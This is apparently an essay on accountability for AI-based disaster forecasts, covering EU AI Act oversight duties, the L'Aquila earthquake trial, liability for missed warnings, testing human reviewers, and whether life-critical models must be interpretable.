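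A label saying "AI forecast" on the alerts in Turkey would not have corrected the magnitude estimate. Labels could still help an emergency manager who sees two maps that agree. If the labels show that both maps come from models trained on the same data, she will know that the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Replaying past disasters in a sandbox would not have exposed the Nevada flaw, so the regulator would also have to interfere with the incoming data on purpose. SAPEA proposes a similar approach, with tests before use and later audits that include "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A red team that cut the line shared by three Nevada stations might have found the flaw before December 2025.

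SAPEA lists gaps between the AI Act's requirements and the tools now used in crises. It says, for example, that developers often document their data poorly and that agencies rarely test human oversight under stress. These complaints are plausible, but SAPEA deliberately did not assess particular products, so its list doesn't show how common each gap is.

A warning service can also fail because someone shuts it down, which model documentation cannot prevent. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network had provided food-security forecasts for almost four decades and covered more than 30 countries when US budget cuts largely shut it down for nearly a year in 2025. SAPEA therefore recommends that Europe become less dependent on data and AI systems that others control.

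SAPEA wants authorities to set their decision rules, including warning thresholds, before a crisis and independently of the tool that produces the forecast. That way, officials can justify a decision even if it turns out badly. SAPEA cites the trial that followed the L'Aquila earthquake as an example of the legal risk when officials confuse an uncertain forecast with a decision about what to do.

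### The L'Aquila trial

By early 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. On 31 March, members of the national commission on major risks met in the city. In a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested people could relax with a glass of wine.

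At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people.

The reassurance was scientifically wrong. It would take about 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, and a series of small earthquakes slightly raises the short-term chance of a large one, though that chance usually remains low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake on a given night from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. "No danger" would still have been false, even if evacuating the whole city might not have been justified, and a family in a fragile old house might have chosen to sleep in the car if they had known the risk.

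Prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of assessing the risk superficially and giving false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Families in the area traditionally went outside after a tremor, and relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because of what officials had said. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

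In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. The judges held him responsible for the reassurance and for only some of the deaths. Italy's highest court upheld the result a year later.

The final judgments therefore separated the scientific assessment from the public message. SAPEA's proposal would have helped with part of the problem, because officials could have followed a rule fixed in advance on what to advise when the chance of an earthquake was low but higher than usual. It would not have stopped an official from claiming more on television than the scientists knew. An agency also needs to agree on how to word such advice and who may give it.

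Punishing false reassurance may encourage officials to warn too often. In January 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, Italian authorities warned people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, of a possible strong earthquake. Thousands spent the night outdoors, but no strong earthquake followed. The verdict may have given officials a reason to warn when in doubt, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused this warning.

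Courts can also hold residents partly responsible. In 2022 a civil court in L'Aquila found victims who died in one collapsed building 30% responsible for their own deaths, because they had stayed inside after the tremors that night.

### When the advice came from a model

If De Bernardinis had been repeating an AI model's output, he would still have chosen the words "no danger". Using a model would also have raised questions about who knew of its weaknesses and who could have done something about them.

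Suppose an AI model misses a flood in a steep valley because its training data came almost entirely from flat land. If the developer knew about this limit and didn't disclose it, the developer bears most of the blame. If the developer disclosed it and the agency used the model in the valley anyway, the agency is more to blame. If a river gauge on the forecaster's screen showed the water rising fast and she ignored it, she shares the blame. But if the agency had given her 200 rivers to watch and 30 seconds for each, the agency was largely responsible for her mistake.

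Courts may divide responsibility differently. A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes companies liable for deaths and injuries caused by defects in products they put on the market after 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one.

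But a missed flood doesn't prove that the model was defective. If a developer accurately states that its model catches 90% of floods, users should expect it to miss about one in ten. A victim would have a stronger case if the developer had hidden how badly the model did in steep valleys. Developers may also argue that a forecast is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

Public agencies often have legal protection against liability for their errors. In November 1980, fishermen drowned in a storm off New England that the US National Weather Service had not forecast, while one of its weather buoys was faulty. A trial court held the government liable, but in *Brown v. United States* (1986) an appeals court reversed the decision because the law protects the government's policy choices, and the court considered how to run the buoys to be such a choice. If judges applied the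 same reasoning to an agency's choice of an AI model, victims of a bad forecast might have a claim only against the developer, or no claim at all.

The AI Act also divides duties between a system's developer and the organisation using it. Developers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that focusing on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. For example, a developer can put a caution on a forecaster's screen, but the employer decides how many alerts the forecaster has to check during a night shift.

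### Human checks that exist only on paper

SAPEA distinguishes systems in which a person must approve each decision from those that act by themselves while a person monitors them and can intervene. It found no evidence on how much human control different uses of AI in crises need. It also accepts the finding from research on human control that a person's approval is meaningful only if that person can understand and question the advice.

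Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a high-risk system from being high-risk. This is sensible, because a reviewer may approve almost everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such reviewers "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A reviewer can also make things worse by blocking correct alerts. In the earlier flood example, acting on an alert costs 1 and an unwarned flood costs 20. Stopping a false alarm therefore saves 1, while blocking a correct alert adds a net cost of 19, so the reviewer does more good than harm only if she stops more than 19 false alarms for every correct alert she blocks. The ratio she needs is lower if false alarms also make people ignore later warnings, and higher if her review delays alerts. If she sees only the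 alerts the system proposes, she can't catch the floods it misses.

An agency can test whether its human review works by mixing faulty forecasts from past events into training shifts. Suppose reviewers see 40 faulty forecasts and 400 sound ones. If they reject 30 of the faulty ones and 4 of the sound ones, they are noticing real problems. If they reject 2 of the faulty ones and 20 of the sound ones, they are rejecting 5% of each, which is no better than choosing at random. The agency should run this test at the speed of a real emergency, because a forecaster who would find every fault in an hour may find almost none in a minute.

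Nobody can approve each earthquake alert in time. SAPEA reads the AI Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions for high-risk tasks, even when time is short. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, which doesn't necessarily mean approving every output. If the rule applied to earthquake alerts, staff might satisfy it by monitoring the system's condition, switching off faulty stations and cancelling false alerts. That would be more honest than giving someone two seconds to approve an alert.

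### What each person needs to know

In Physics Today's *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, researchers at a US institute for trustworthy AI name forecasters and emergency managers as their main users. Others in the warning chain, and those who examine it afterwards, need different evidence.

| Who | What they must decide | Evidence they can use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release or change the model | Training data, failed cases, explanation methods, stress tests | Weeks or months |
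| Forecaster | Whether to accept this forecast | The model's record in similar weather, other models, new observations | Minutes to hours |
| Emergency manager | Whether to close roads or evacuate | Calibrated probability, likely impact, the latest time at which acting still helps | Usually hours for a river flood |
| Investigator | What failed and who could have prevented it | Saved inputs, model version, thresholds, messages, records of what staff saw | Months or years |
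| Resident | Whether to leave or take shelter | The danger, place, time and action; before the season, the system's record | Seconds to hours |

The same document can't serve all five audiences. A heatmap may help a developer find a fault, but it would only delay a resident who has to leave. The resident needs a plain instruction, which wouldn't help the developer understand why the model failed.

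The emergency manager's needs are the easiest to overlook. A forecaster may tell her that the chance of a flood is 20% and that a better forecast will be available in six hours. If evacuating the district takes eight hours and the water may arrive in ten, she has to decide within two hours and can't wait for the better forecast. A system that gave her that deadline along with the probability would be more useful than one that explained how it had calculated the 20%.

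After a missed flood, an investigator can run the forecast again if the agency has saved the model's weights, its exact inputs and any random numbers it used. She can then replace a faulty gauge reading with the correct one and see whether the model would have predicted the flood. This can show what caused an error even if nobody can explain the model's internal workings. A forecaster's judgement can't be rerun in the same way, so the agency also needs to record what the forecaster saw, when they saw it and what they changed.

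Such records take little storage compared with the forecasts. An agency doesn't need to store every map from a 1,000-member ensemble if it can recreate the maps from the inputs and settings. But if a company runs the model on its own computers and replaces the old version without keeping a copy, the agency may never learn why a warning failed. The agency can prevent this by requiring the company, in the contract, to keep each version for several years and give investigators access.

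### Should life-critical models have to be interpretable?

Some researchers, of whom Cynthia Rudin is the best known, would require interpretable models wherever a mistake can be fatal. Others would accept an opaque model if the evidence from tests were strong enough. The philosopher Alex John London defended this second view in 2019, noting that doctors have long used treatments such as lithium without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed that they were effective.

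The medical comparison is weaker for disasters because a drug trial can include thousands of patients, while a river may produce only a handful of severe floods in a century. Someone who can read a model has another way to check it. In a simple points-based rule, for example, they can easily see that more rain never lowers the risk. A developer can test an opaque model with heavier and heavier rain, but can't try every combination of conditions.

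Defenders of opaque models can reply that people can read a rule without noticing what is wrong with it. ShakeAlert's requirement for four stations was easy to understand, yet its safeguards failed when several stations gave false readings together. Interpretable models need testing too, because a readable flood rule may contain the wrong rainfall threshold, and only data from past floods can establish the right one.

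Whether a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how often conditions arise in which the opaque one performs poorly. Suppose a readable flood model catches 85% of floods in all conditions, while an opaque one catches 90% in familiar conditions but only 40% in unfamiliar ones, and both raise equally many false alarms. If a share q of floods comes in unfamiliar conditions, the opaque model catches (90 − 50q)% overall, which equals the readable model's 85% when q is 10%. Requiring the readable model would therefore mean missing more floods if q is below 10% and fewer if it is above.

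Nobody knows the value of q for the worst floods, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about which model to use. Experiments that withhold past disasters from the training data can narrow the disagreement. A system that switches to the readable model when the weather looks unfamiliar can also narrow it, although software can't always recognise unfamiliar weather.

ECMWF has published a view between the two positions, from one of its researchers. Because forecasting extremes leaves little margin for error, the researcher values explanation methods as a way to check that opaque models are working as intended. This approach avoids giving up accuracy, but it relies on explanations that may misrepresent the model.

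The argument for requiring interpretability is much stronger for the decision to warn than for the weather forecast. No interpretable model can yet produce a competitive global forecast, so banning opaque models would mean giving up useful forecasts, including the most accurate hurricane track forecasts of 2025. But an agency can usually write its warning threshold, its choice of who receives an alert and its conditions for cancelling one as rules that an official, a judge or a resident can read. An agency that leaves those choices to a neural network has to show that doing so saves enough lives to justify losing readable rules.

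A readable threshold can't make up for a badly calibrated forecast, so the agency still needs strong test evidence for the model behind the threshold. It should publish the results for severe events separately from the average.
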